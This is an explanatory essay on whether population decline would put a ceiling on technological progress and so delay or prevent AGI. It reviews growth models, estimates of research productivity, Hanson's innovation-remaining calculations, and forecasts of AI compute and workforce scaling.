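K is the capital stock, s is the share of income that people invest, δ is the yearly rate at which capital wears out, and η is the yearly rate at which the population shrinks. Population decline raises capital per person because fewer people share the same machines. As capital per person rises, each additional machine adds less output, so output per unit of capital, Y/K, falls. If η is larger than δ, Y/K falls towards zero and capital per person grows forever, at a rate that approaches η − δ. If δ is larger, capital per person settles at a constant level and stops adding to growth.

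If capital never wore out (δ = 0) and earned the usual third of income, a 1 percent annual population decline would raise income per person by about 0.33 percent a year without new ideas. But Jones estimates that capital wears out by at least 3 to 5 percent a year, while population declines by perhaps 1 percent or less. For this growth to occur at δ = 3 percent, world fertility would have to settle below about 0.85 children per woman. A few countries are near that level, but no forecaster discussed so far expects the whole world to fall that low.

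Jones's reply is probably right about the numbers, but the threshold is less firm than it looks. Daitoh (2020), in *Rates of Population Decline in Solow and Semi-Endogenous Growth Models*, agrees that the rates of decline these models require seem larger than the evidence supports, but shows that spillovers from accumulated knowledge can lower the required rate to a realistic one.

Natural resources are a harder case for Jones because ore deposits, unlike machines, do not wear out. Sasaki and Mino (2021), in *Effects of Exhaustible Resources and Declining Population on Economic Growth*, found that long-run growth in output per person can be positive whether the population is rising or falling. In response to arguments from abundant resources, Jones questions whether Robinson Crusoe, alone on an earth full of land and minerals, would have an extremely high income. If people and resources are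 poor substitutes, one person can use only so much land or ore, so income stays finite however much there is. Jones cites another of Sasaki's papers, which similarly found that when machines are poor substitutes for people, only technological progress determines long-run growth.

Most of this dispute doesn't matter for AGI, however, because Sasaki and Hoshida accept that technological progress falls to zero. The result is even starker in their model than in Jones's, because the share of workers in research reaches zero within a finite time. Incomes could still grow, but with no researchers, nobody would be inventing anything. Capital per person could help only indirectly, if richer societies chose to pay for more research.

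### Can productivity outpace a falling population?

*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2 October 2026) seems to contradict Jones directly. In its model, which includes a research sector, productivity and output "can still outpace the declining population" if the research channel is strong enough.

Their model differs from Jones's in several ways. People save a fixed share of output, and a fixed part of those savings pays for research. A fixed share of workers are researchers. New knowledge depends on existing knowledge, research spending and the number of researchers, each raised to its own power. Most importantly, some knowledge becomes obsolete every year, whereas ideas in Jones's model last forever.

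Le Van and colleagues look for a balanced growth path, on which knowledge, capital and output each change at a constant rate. On this path, when rates are small, knowledge changes at about ψ times the rate of population change. The value of ψ (psi) depends on the exponents in the production and research equations. With their baseline values, ψ is 0.65, so if the population grows by 2 percent a year, knowledge grows by about 1.3 percent. All of their simulations assume a growing population.

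If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year instead, the same formula makes knowledge shrink by about 0.65 percent a year. The population would halve in about 70 years and knowledge in about 107, so knowledge "outpaces" population in the sense that it declines more slowly. This is a bleaker result than Jones's, in which technology does not decline.

Output per person also depends on how much output rises when capital and labour both double and knowledge stays the same. In the baseline, output less than doubles. Fewer workers then means slightly more output for each, and with a 1 percent population decline output per person rises by about 0.05 percent a year. The paper also considers the more common assumption that output doubles, in which case output per person falls by about 0.1 percent a year. Jones's own output equation makes the same assumption in a simpler form, without capital.

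Making research more efficient raises knowledge growth only temporarily. When Le Van and colleagues double research efficiency in one experiment, knowledge growth jumps by up to 2.7 percentage points, then drifts back to exactly its old long-run rate. Saving more, spending more on research and moving workers into research also have only temporary effects. Whether the research channel is "sufficiently strong" depends on the exponents in the equations, which describe how discovery works and which governments cannot easily change.

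Knowledge can grow on the balanced path while the population shrinks only if existing knowledge makes further discovery so much easier that growth is nearly self-sustaining. With the other baseline values unchanged, this would require a β below about 0.06 in Jones's notation, but Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 3.1 for the American economy as a whole. Le Van and colleagues also prove that such a path is unstable, so an economy that started slightly off it would generally move further away.

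Jones's model is a special case of the new paper's model, with no research spending and no obsolescence. The new paper excludes this case because its results require some obsolescence. If ideas never become obsolete, knowledge cannot decline, steadily or otherwise. It rises slowly towards a limit, as Jones found. The two papers are consistent, and the newer one gives no reason to expect discovery to continue at a steady pace as the population shrinks unless β is close to zero.

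## Whether discovery really depends on the number of people

The ceiling on technology depends on two quantities that economists try to measure: λ, how much extra discovery extra people bring, and β, how fast ideas get harder to find. Most of the evidence on β comes from a single paper co-written by Jones, who derived the ceiling, so it matters whether other evidence agrees.

### How economists measure research productivity

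*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity one field at a time. The four economists count researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so that a general pay rise isn't counted as extra research.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so research productivity has fallen more than 18-fold in a field famous for rapid progress.

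"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares research effort with the rate of progress in several areas. For crops, it measures progress by the growth in yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. For medicine, it uses new drugs and the years of life saved from cancer and heart disease, and for individual firms, growth in sales, staff or market value. Research effort rose in most of these cases without a matching rise in the rate of progress.

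The reason for studying single products is that national figures can show research productivity falling when it hasn't fallen for any product. Suppose an economy doubles both its number of products and its number of researchers, and each product keeps improving at the same rate. National figures would show twice the research and no extra growth, even though the researchers on each product were as productive as before. The chip and crop cases show that this can't be the whole explanation for the national decline, because productivity also fell within single lines of research.

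Research productivity in the American economy as a whole has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or about 5 percent a year. The notes to *What We Owe The Future* put the rise in research effort at about 22-fold, which implies that growth in total factor productivity roughly halved. At that rate of decline, a country has to double its research effort every 14 years or so to keep growing at the same pace. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy reviews the paper behind the 41-fold estimate alongside other studies and reports the same pattern of rising effort across varied fields.

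The count of researchers is the weakest part of the method, because formal research budgets leave out a lot of innovation. In a survey cited in MacAskill's notes, firms said that research and development spending covered only 55 percent of their innovation costs. A constant gap would not change the trend, but if inventors in the 1930s did more of their work in ordinary workshops, outside any research budget, than inventors do now, then research effort has grown more slowly than the statistics suggest and research productivity has fallen less.

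### From falling productivity to a value for β

If λ is 1, research productivity in Jones's idea production function equals α × A^(−β), so it falls β times as fast as technology rises. This gives

β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth in technology

In the American economy, research productivity fell 5.1 percent a year while technology grew about 1.65 percent a year, which gives a β of 3.1. For chips, research productivity fell 18-fold over some 43 years, or 6.7 percent a year, but transistor density grew about 35 percent a year, so β is only 0.2.

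The value of β depends on how technology is measured, so the chip and economy-wide figures can't be compared directly. The chip figure looks far more hopeful, but doubling the number of transistors on a chip is a much smaller achievement than doubling the productivity of a whole economy. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy. Calculating the ceilings on income requires the economy-wide figure.

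That figure is also open to dispute, because total factor productivity leaves out the extra machines and buildings that better technology makes worth having, and so may understate what technology contributes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made several estimates for MacAskill, therefore recalculated β using output per person. American output per person grew 3.7-fold between 1950 and 2014, about 2 percent a year, while research effort grew about 12-fold, or 4 percent a year. Dividing 4 by 2 gives a β of 2, which means each doubling of technology takes four times the research effort. MacAskill uses this value in his book, though he thinks it may be too cautious. Output per person includes one-time gains unrelated to technology, which pushes β down, while the reliance on formal research budgets pushes it up.

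Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief comment on an earlier version of the paper, questions the word "harder". Bloom and colleagues count ideas as harder to find when the same number of researchers no longer produces the same percentage growth, and the commentator asks why that should be the benchmark. Someone could reasonably prefer absolute gains. If each researcher adds a fixed amount to technology every year, however advanced it already is, research has become no harder in that sense, yet percentage growth from the same number of researchers still halves each time technology doubles. This case is a β of 1 in Jones's notation, and a shrinking population still puts a ceiling on income. If population shrinks by 1 percent a year and technology initially grows by 1 percent a year, the ceiling is twice today's income, compared with 1.6 times at a β of 3.

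The data also give a better estimate of the ratio of β to λ than of either parameter alone. While growth is steady, β times the growth rate of technology must equal λ times the growth rate of research effort, so the American figures imply that β is about three times λ. That ratio is consistent with extra researchers helping a lot while ideas get harder to find quickly, and also with extra researchers mostly duplicating each other's work while ideas get harder to find slowly.

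### A 500-fold fall since 1800

MacAskill extends the comparison back to 1800 and estimates that research productivity has fallen at least 500-fold. Productivity growth in the most advanced economies has stayed roughly level or slowed a little over that period. English productivity grew by about 1.7 percent a year between 1810 and 1870, which is within a factor of two of American growth since the Second World War. Any large rise in research effort must therefore mean a fall in research productivity of about the same size.

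Aschenbrenner estimated the rise in effort in two ways. The first assumes that effort grew 3 percent a year in the nineteenth century, based on two pairs of historical case studies, and 4 percent a year in the twentieth. That gives about a thousandfold rise over the two centuries.

The second method multiplies growth in the number of people who could contribute to research by growth in the share who did. In 1800, the pool of potential contributors was around 190 million people in Europe and a few million in the United States. Today it is the 3.6 billion people in upper-middle-income and richer countries, so it has grown at least 15-fold. The share of people doing research grew about ninefold after 1930 and, on a cautious guess, a little over threefold before that, or 30-fold in all. Together, these figures imply that the number of researchers grew 450-fold, which MacAskill rounds to 500.

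These numbers are rough, and the nineteenth-century ones are little more than informed guesses, but they can still be used to check β. If productivity in the leading countries grew by 1.7 percent a year for two hundred years, it rose about 29-fold. A 500-fold fall in research productivity then implies a β of about 1.8, and a thousandfold fall implies about 2. The long record fits Aschenbrenner's value of 2 better than the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues found, although it shares the weakness that nobody counted the clockmakers and farmers who made improvements in 1800.

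### Regions cut off from one another

These estimates assume that more researchers produce more ideas. To test this, we would want several isolated worlds with different numbers of people. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer described something close to this in prehistory. After the last glacial period ended about 12,000 years ago, rising seas divided humanity into regions that had almost no contact for thousands of years. The largest was Africa, Europe and Asia together, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, which lies between Tasmania and the Australian mainland.

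By 1500, when European voyages were reconnecting the world's separated regions, the larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas with their cities and farms, then Australia, then Tasmania. On Flinders Island, the smallest of these regions, the population had died out. Kremer argues that larger regions held more people, who had more ideas, and that those ideas spread within each region but not beyond it.

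Five regions is a small sample, but chance alone would put them in exactly the right order only once in 120 tries, so coincidence is a poor explanation. However, large regions differ from small ones in more than population. They have more kinds of climate, more plants and animals to domesticate, and more neighbours to trade with. The regions also didn't start at the same level of technology, since people in Mesopotamia were already farming around 10,000 BC and people elsewhere were not. MacAskill points out that the gap between the regions still widened afterwards, but a head start in farming could have widened it regardless of population size.

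The two smallest cases may reflect lost knowledge as well as slow discovery. Tasmanians lost technologies that their ancestors had, though Jones notes that Kremer thought such losses "of limited importance when looking at the world as a whole". A few thousand people on an island can fail to pass on what they know, but it doesn't follow that eight billion people discover things twice as fast as four billion. Kremer's comparison is decent evidence that λ is above zero over very long periods, but almost no evidence about its value.

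### What the statistics miss

The forecaster Eli Lifland, in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), accepts that research effort has grown 500-fold but doubts that the results have stayed flat. Many of the most talented people now work on software, and national statistics barely count what users gain from it. A free search engine, for example, adds to GDP mainly through its advertising revenue. Lifland predicts that many highly productive people would rather give up half their salary than the internet. He also thinks that discoveries take time to affect GDP, though he is particularly unsure of this. He finds it plausible that "effective" productivity growth has risen 5-fold to 50-fold since 1800, which would mean that research productivity has fallen only 10-fold to 100-fold.

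MacAskill replies that economists who have tried to correct for free digital goods have mostly found that they explain only a small part of the recent slowdown. He adds that the statistics probably missed even more before 1970, when people were getting telephones, radio, much better lighting and running water. Mismeasurement can hide a rise in progress only if it has become worse over time. Lifland is unconvinced by this argument because he thinks the internet has done more for research than the telephone did.

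His numbers are hard to accept in full. Five times the growth rate of early nineteenth-century England is 8.5 percent a year, which would double living standards about every eight years. Fifty times is 85 percent a year. Delays between discovery and use could explain some of the difference, but hardly that much. The objection also does not apply to chips and crops, because Bloom and colleagues measured progress there in transistors and harvests. Lifland first thought research productivity might not have fallen at all, but he now disputes only how far it fell.

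### New fields and easy discoveries

MacAskill argues that discovery has become much harder. He contrasts Albert Einstein, who transformed physics in 1905 while working as a patent clerk, with the Large Hadron Collider, which took a quarter of a century to plan and build and cost nearly 5 billion dollars. Lifland objects that Einstein's work and the collider belong to much the same line of physics. He argues that returns diminish within an established way of doing research, but that a new one makes easy discoveries possible again. His example is deep learning, where researchers quickly found several simple improvements after the GPT-3 language model appeared in 2020.

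The objection has some force against the case studies, which follow one product for decades and so miss researchers moving to more promising work. It is weaker against the economy-wide figure, which covers the arrival of antibiotics, the transistor, molecular biology and the internet. Research productivity still fell by about 5 percent a year over that period, so new fields did not open often enough to make up for the exhaustion of old ones. If the chance of opening a new field depends on how many people are looking, a shrinking population will open fewer.

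An eighty-year average can still mislead if one future field is far more productive than any in the record. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a post on the Progress Forum, argues that ideas do get harder to find, but that people also get better at finding them, and that growth has sped up over the long run. However, it lists "more total inputs" among the reasons, and for most of history much of the extra input came from a growing population. The past acceleration is therefore a poor guide to what happens when the population shrinks.

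### Harder to find, or harder to use?

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It divides the path from research to growth into finding ideas and turning those ideas into growth. Bloom and colleagues compare research directly with growth, so they can't tell which step is weak. To measure ideas, Fort and colleagues built a 45-year record of patenting by every American firm.

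The first step, from research to patents, looks healthy. Patents per unit of research input have risen, and a given percentage increase in research still brings at least as large a percentage increase in patents as it used to. In the second step, from patents to productivity, firms whose patenting grows faster also have faster growth in labour productivity, and that relationship has stayed fairly steady. But firms' average productivity growth has declined after allowing for growth in their patents.

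If firms now patent smaller advances, the number of patents could rise even as discovery gets harder. The steady link between patents and productivity counts against this, since smaller advances should have weakened it. But the study covers only patenting firms in one country. It leaves out the public and university research that many patents draw on, which may have become harder without affecting patent counts.

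If Fort and colleagues are right, the slowdown comes from outside research. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* concludes that more and better researchers are the remedy if lower gains per researcher are the main constraint, but that adding researchers may help less if the constraint lies elsewhere.

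Fewer researchers should still mean fewer patents and less growth, because Fort and colleagues find that research still produces patents and that patents are still associated with productivity growth. Their evidence weakens the case for a high β and strengthens the claim that research effort matters. Even with β at zero, income would level off.

### Institutions and headcount

MacAskill's notes cite historical figures that fit the view that laws, schools, printing and tolerance matter more to discovery than the number of people. Baghdad's scholars led the world in several sciences in the ninth century. Between the eighth and twelfth centuries, the largest libraries in Muslim societies held hundreds of thousands of books, while the largest in western Europe held fewer than a thousand. Scientific progress in the Islamic world slowed markedly after 1200, though historians disagree about when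 and by how much. In the eighteenth century, Ottoman presses printed about 50,000 copies of books and European presses about a billion, or 20,000 times as many. Europe also had more people than the Ottoman Empire, but the difference in population was far smaller.

The 500-fold estimate supports the same conclusion. The world's population has grown about eightfold since 1800, so population growth accounts for only a small part of the rise in research effort. The remaining factor of about 60 came from countries joining the scientific world and from a larger share of their people doing research, and institutions contributed a great deal to both.

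In Jones's equations, better institutions raise α, the productivity of research. Suppose reforms to universities, funding and patent law doubled the rate of discovery overnight. With β = 3, λ = 1 and a 1 percent yearly population decline, the ceiling would rise from 1.6 to 1.9 times today's income. That gain is valuable but happens only once, as with better schooling. MacAskill likewise thinks more efficient science is very unlikely to raise the growth rate permanently. The objection is strong as an account of the past two centuries and for the next few decades, when good institutions could matter more than births, but it is weaker over the centuries in which the population argument applies.

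### How far the ceiling moves

The disputes above amount to different values of β and λ. The table gives the income ceiling as a multiple of today's income for several combinations, with initial growth and population decline both at 1 percent a year. With a β of 1, every researcher adds a fixed amount. A β of 5 is higher than any economy-wide estimate here, though Bloom and colleagues found values above 3 for several crops.

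| Effect of doubling the number of researchers | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery doubles (λ = 1) | 2.0× | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| Discovery rises by 41% (λ = 1/2) | 3.0× | 1.9× | 1.6× |
| Discovery rises by 19% (λ = 1/4) | 5.0× | 2.4× | 1.8× |

If λ is 1, β hardly matters. Raising β from 1 to 5 lowers the ceiling only from 2.0 to 1.4 times today's income, so even if Bloom and colleagues overestimated β threefold, progress should still run out after income has doubled. The value of λ matters more, at least when β is low. The ceiling formula contains λ only in the product λη, so halving λ has the same effect as halving the rate at which the population shrinks.

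The American record requires β to be about three times λ, so some cells fit it better than others. If λ is 1/2, the matching β is 1.5, the ceiling is 2.5 times today's income, and technology takes about 120 years to get halfway there. If λ is 1/4, β is 0.75, the ceiling is 6.3 times today's income, and getting halfway takes about 320 years. If λ is 1, β is 3 and getting halfway takes 49 years.

Someone who believes that extra researchers mostly duplicate each other's work can therefore accept all the evidence on falling research productivity and still expect several centuries of useful progress. None of the evidence here measures λ well. Bloom and colleagues assume a value for it, Kremer's comparison of regions suggests only that it is positive, and patents per firm don't capture duplication between firms. Until someone measures it, plausible ceilings on income range from about one and a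 half to about six times today's level.

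## How much research is left, and whether AGI needs more

A limit on technological progress would prevent AGI only if AGI required technology beyond that limit. Economists can roughly estimate how many more discoveries a shrinking population will make. Nobody has a good estimate of how many of those discoveries AGI would require, though the growth rate of AI's inputs gives some idea.

### Hanson's count of the remaining years

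Hanson assumes that the world finds innovations at a rate roughly proportional to the size of its economy. On Overcoming Bias, he argues that people take the easiest and most valuable innovations first, which slows growth, but that a richer world that knows more can pursue more innovations, which speeds growth up. He infers that these two effects roughly cancel out, because the world economy has grown roughly exponentially apart from a few rare jumps.

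On this view, technology depends on the total amount the world has ever produced. That total keeps multiplying in a growing economy but approaches a limit in one that shrinks for ever. Hanson therefore asks how long a growing economy would take to produce as much as the shrinking one ever will.

Set output at the peak to 1 a year. An economy with doubling time D produces 2^(t/D) in year t, and over T years this adds up to

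(D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

An economy with halving time H produces 2^(−t/H) in year t, and over its whole future this adds up to

H / ln 2

Setting the two totals equal gives 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D, and so

T = D × log2(1 + H/D)

Suppose the economy used to double every 20 years (D) and now halves every 60 (H). Then 1 + H/D is 4, its base-2 logarithm is 2, and T is 20 × 2 = 40 years. The shrinking economy would produce as much innovation over its entire future as 40 more years of growth would have.

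Hanson assumes the economy keeps growing for another 30 years before it starts to shrink, and adds those years to T. He sets D to 23.9 years, the world economy's average doubling time since 1980.

| Halving time | Fertility he pairs with it | Total innovation still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.05 | 58 years' worth |
| 60 years | 1.48 | 73 years' worth |
| 120 years | 1.68 | 92 years' worth |

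The totals are years of progress at the familiar pace, which a shrinking world would take centuries to make. The total in the last row is a little high. If replacement is 2.1 children per woman, a population averaging 1.68 halves in about 93 years, which lowers that total to 85.

The answer isn't very sensitive to the inputs because it depends on a logarithm. Doubling the halving time from 60 to 120 years adds only 19 years of innovation. Using Hanson's shorter doubling time of 20 years, for the period since 1961, changes the middle figure from 73 to 70.

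He thinks the estimate is, if anything, too high, because a real economy would slow down before it peaked. It would also lose economies of scale as it shrank, so output would eventually fall faster than population. He adapted Jones's equations so that output depended on both workers and machines. With the return on machines held constant, innovation still stopped if the number of workers kept falling, so more capital didn't help.

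One reader of Overcoming Bias objected that Europe lost half its people to the Black Death and then had the Renaissance. But the plague was a single shock from which the population recovered, while the formula describes a decline that never ends. Another reader thought this much innovation would be enough to make fertility irrelevant, through radical life extension or artificial wombs. Hanson had already argued in his post that inventors must also work out the practical details, bring down costs and get past regulators before the innovation runs out.

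He applies the same deadline to AI and writes on Overcoming Bias that reaching human-level AI in time will be "quite a challenge", more so if governments slow AI down on purpose. The post doesn't estimate how much innovation human-level AI needs, so his formula neither supports nor contradicts this judgement. His 73 years end in 2097, so the judgement dates from about 2024. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, describes how AI models have improved. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could complete about half of software and research tasks that take a human expert a few minutes. By September 2026, leading models could complete about half of those that take an expert more than 16 hours. They were still much less reliable on long and poorly defined work, but seventy more years of progress at the usual pace now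 looks like a lot.

### Counting in years of peak effort

The remaining research can also be counted in years at the peak level of effort. This calculation is not Hanson's and follows from Jones's idea production function. If the population shrinks at rate η, all future research adds up to

1 / (λ × η)

years of peak effort. For η = 1 percent, that is again 100 years if λ is 1, and 200 years if λ is 1/2.

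One of Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias proposed a similar measure, 2H + S, where S is the number of years until the decline starts. With H = 60 and S = 30, it gives 150 years of innovation at today's rate. The idea is sound, but the multiplier should be about 1.44 instead of 2, because a quantity that halves every H years adds up to H / ln 2 years' worth at its starting rate. That makes the total about 117 years.

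The table compares the two ways of counting the research done after the peak.

| Halving time | Years at the old growth rate (Hanson) | Years at peak effort, λ = 1 | Years at peak effort, λ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 28 | 43 | 87 |
| 60 years | 43 | 87 | 173 |
| 120 years | 62 | 173 | 346 |

Hanson's numbers are smaller because a growing economy does more research each year than the year before. It can do in 43 years the research that would take an economy of constant size 87 years.

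If research effort has grown by 4 percent a year, as it did in the United States after 1950, all past research adds up to 25 years of work at today's level. A world whose research effort fell by 1 percent a year from now on would still do another 100 years' worth, four times as much as in all of history. If AGI needs less than that, a falling population could delay it but not prevent it.

This comparison is too optimistic if progress depends on the proportional increase in total research. At 4 percent growth, the total doubles about every 17 years and grows fivefold in 40. A hundred years of peak effort would also multiply the total by five, from 25 years' worth of peak effort to 125, so it would bring only as much progress as 40 years at the old pace.

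### A small field in a large economy

These totals cover research of every kind, but AGI depends mainly on AI research. A small field can grow for a long time by drawing people and money from other fields, even while the population falls.

Counts of AI researchers vary with the definition. The Mainstream's *India ranks second in global AI talent pool* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which counted 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. This ranking probably misses much of China's workforce, because Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the same survey, finds that China leads the world in AI publications and patents. *Talent In, Talent Out*, from the European think tank interface, uses a broader category and follows more than 1.6 million technical AI professionals,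 many of whom build products and don't do research. It also excludes China's domestic workforce.

Even the countries with the most AI researchers per head could have many more. Switzerland and Singapore lead with about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, according to Stanford HAI. South Korea has about 800 researchers per 100,000 people across all fields. The two counts use different methods, but the gap is wide enough to show that AI could employ several times its present share of the population.

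The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have grown much faster than any population shrinks. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by March 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind more than tripled their staff over the same period. At 1.48 children per woman, a population halves every 60 years and would take two centuries to shrink tenfold, so OpenAI's growth in about four years would offset that whole decline. Not all of those employees do research, but the comparison would be similar if only a third did.

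Training new researchers is slower. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 percent between 2022 and 2024, or about 10 percent a year. All of that increase went to universities, so companies must have found most of their new staff among earlier graduates, in other fields and in other countries. Migration does not add to the world's total number of researchers, and the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

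Computing power has grown faster than the workforce. Stanford HAI estimates that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025. *AI scaling*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the computing power of the new AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The computing power used to train the largest language models has grown faster still, at about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, partly because developers have devoted a rising share of their chips to their largest models.

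Spending has risen just as steeply. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to 40 billion a year, up from 433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

A falling birth rate has no visible effect on numbers like these. Fertility changes any country's supply of 30-year-old engineers by at most a few percent a year, while AI developers' budgets change by several hundred percent.

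### Why the build-up has to end

AI's inputs can grow faster than the economy only while their share of it rises. If Anthropic's computing bill kept growing fourfold a year from 40 billion dollars, it would reach 10 trillion in four years, nearly a tenth of everything the world now produces. One company is unlikely to spend that much, and several can't all do so for long. The supply of researchers is also limited. The United States, India and Germany have about 320,000 AI authors and inventors between them. Fewer than five doublings would bring that number to roughly nine million, the number of researchers in all fields worldwide. Todd thinks the workforce that advances AI may need to double every one to three years to sustain progress. At that pace, AI would absorb every researcher on earth within five to fifteen years.

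Long before that, more practical limits would apply:

- **Chips.** TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the leading AI chips, used to devote most of its most advanced capacity to mobile phones. AI chips now take about half of it, according to 80,000 Hours. After one more doubling, supply could grow only as fast as TSMC built new factories. These need lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, which might be able to support growth in chip production of only 20 percent a year from 2029. If chips also became 30 percent more efficient each year, computing power would grow by about 50 percent a year, far below the present rate.
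- **Electricity.** AI chips could use 4 percent of American electricity by 2028. A further tenfold increase would take 40 percent.
- **Cash.** The combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Beyond that point, they have to borrow, sell shares or run down savings.
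- **Time.** Developers have also trained their models for longer, by a factor of 1.4 each year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't pay, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018.

Some of these limits may loosen. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could pay two or three times the usual price. TSMC has invested only 150 billion dollars over five years and could invest far more if AI earned trillions. An earlier Epoch AI study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, estimated that by 2030 chip production could support a training run 5,000 to 300,000 times larger than GPT-4's. But each of these responses raises AI's share of the world's resources further, and that share can't exceed 100 percent.

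Data is the one input that depends directly on how many people there are, because people write most of the text that language models learn from. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words, and Epoch AI projected that it would grow by only 50 percent by 2030. This matters less than it used to, because models now generate much of their own training material through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed.

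### Who expects a slowdown, and when

Forecasters who have studied these limits mostly expect the build-up to slow sometime between 2027 and 2032, but they disagree about what will slow it.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published in September 2025, argues that larger expansions of computing power take longer. An AI developer can rent 30 million dollars' worth of chips almost at once. Buying up to a billion dollars' worth takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors are also unlikely to commit a trillion dollars before they know whether the last hundred billion paid off, so they expand in steps. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year of delay. OpenAI's stock of computing power was worth more than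 15 billion dollars and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but the growing delays push that date to about 2035.

The slowdown hasn't appeared in the spending figures yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have since increased their computing budgets three- and fourfold a year, faster than the trend that Epoch AI expected to weaken. Chip sales have grown more slowly than in 2023, when they grew roughly sixfold, but Epoch AI finds no statistically significant decline in their growth since 2024. The researchers had also named ways around the delays. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the typical year or two. The argument about lead times concerns investments much larger than today's, so it is too early in 2026 to reject it.

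The philosopher Toby Ord expects a slowdown for a different reason: he thinks computing power now brings less progress than it did. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argued that reinforcement learning makes poor use of extra computing power and that the growth of pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, had stalled. Developers would then have to get more of their gains by letting models think for longer, which raises the cost of every answer. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought developers could still increase the computing power used for reinforcement learning perhaps tenfold before it matched that of pre-training, and then perhaps tenfold again. He also noted that reinforcement learning works only for skills whose results a computer can check.

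A post on the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, replies that progress would continue even if AI investment stopped rising as a share of the economy. Better algorithms make computing power about three times more effective every year, and better hardware adds another factor of 1.4, so effective computing power would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace even if the inputs to algorithm research grew more slowly. Todd thinks they would not, because researchers need computing power for experiments and each discovery makes the next one harder. If ideas in AI get harder to find, as they do in other fields, the threefold gain depends partly on the rapid growth in investment and would shrink as that growth slowed.

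Todd expects the turning point between 2028 and 2032. If computing power grows by only 50 percent a year, he expects two years' worth of recent progress to take three to five years, or five to seven if the research workforce also stops growing quickly. The yearly chance of reaching AGI would then drop substantially, because it is highest when the inputs are growing fastest. The first version of his article, *The case for AGI by 2030* (Todd 2025), also placed the limits around 2030, but his forecasts of what AI would achieve before then have been too cautious. In August 2025, he expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but it had already solved nearly all of them by September 2026.

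The population argument depends on the slowest of the three futures Todd describes. In it, AI becomes superhuman at clearly defined tasks but never learns to handle long, messy projects whose results nobody can quickly check. AI companies run out of clearly defined tasks to automate, their revenue stops growing, and investment in research slows. Human researchers remain the bottleneck, and the world otherwise looks much as it does now for decades. Assuming no major pause, Todd gives about a 30 percent chance that AI won't have transformed the world by 2036, whether because of this scenario or another, though he says this estimate could easily move by 25 points from one day to the next.

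### What a slow second stage could deliver

As with the number of researchers, the growth rate of AI research effort is the growth rate of the economy plus the growth rate of the share that goes to AI. During the build-up, nearly all the growth comes from the rising share. Once the share stops rising, AI research can grow only as fast as the economy, and population then matters.

Hanson's formula can also be used to calculate how much research this second stage adds. The figures below use his method but are not estimates he has published. They assume that AI research effort doubles either every year or every two years until the build-up ends. The number of machine-learning papers has roughly doubled every two years, which supports the slower rate, while OpenAI's hiring supports the faster one. Each cell gives the number of extra years of build-up that would have produced as much research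 as is done after the build-up ends.

| AI research effort after the build-up ends | Had doubled every year | Had doubled every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks at once, halving every 60 years for ever | 5.9 | 9.9 |
| Grows with the economy for 30 years, then halves every 60 years for ever | 7.5 | 13 |
| Stays constant for 1,000 years | 9.4 | 17 |
| Grows with the economy for 300 years | 17 | 32 |

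The second row is closest to the population argument. All the AI research that people would ever do after the build-up equals what another 7.5 to 13 years of the build-up would produce. Hanson calculated 73 years for the economy as a whole on the same path. The figure is smaller for AI because AI research is growing so fast now that even centuries of steady effort would add only a few doublings to the total.

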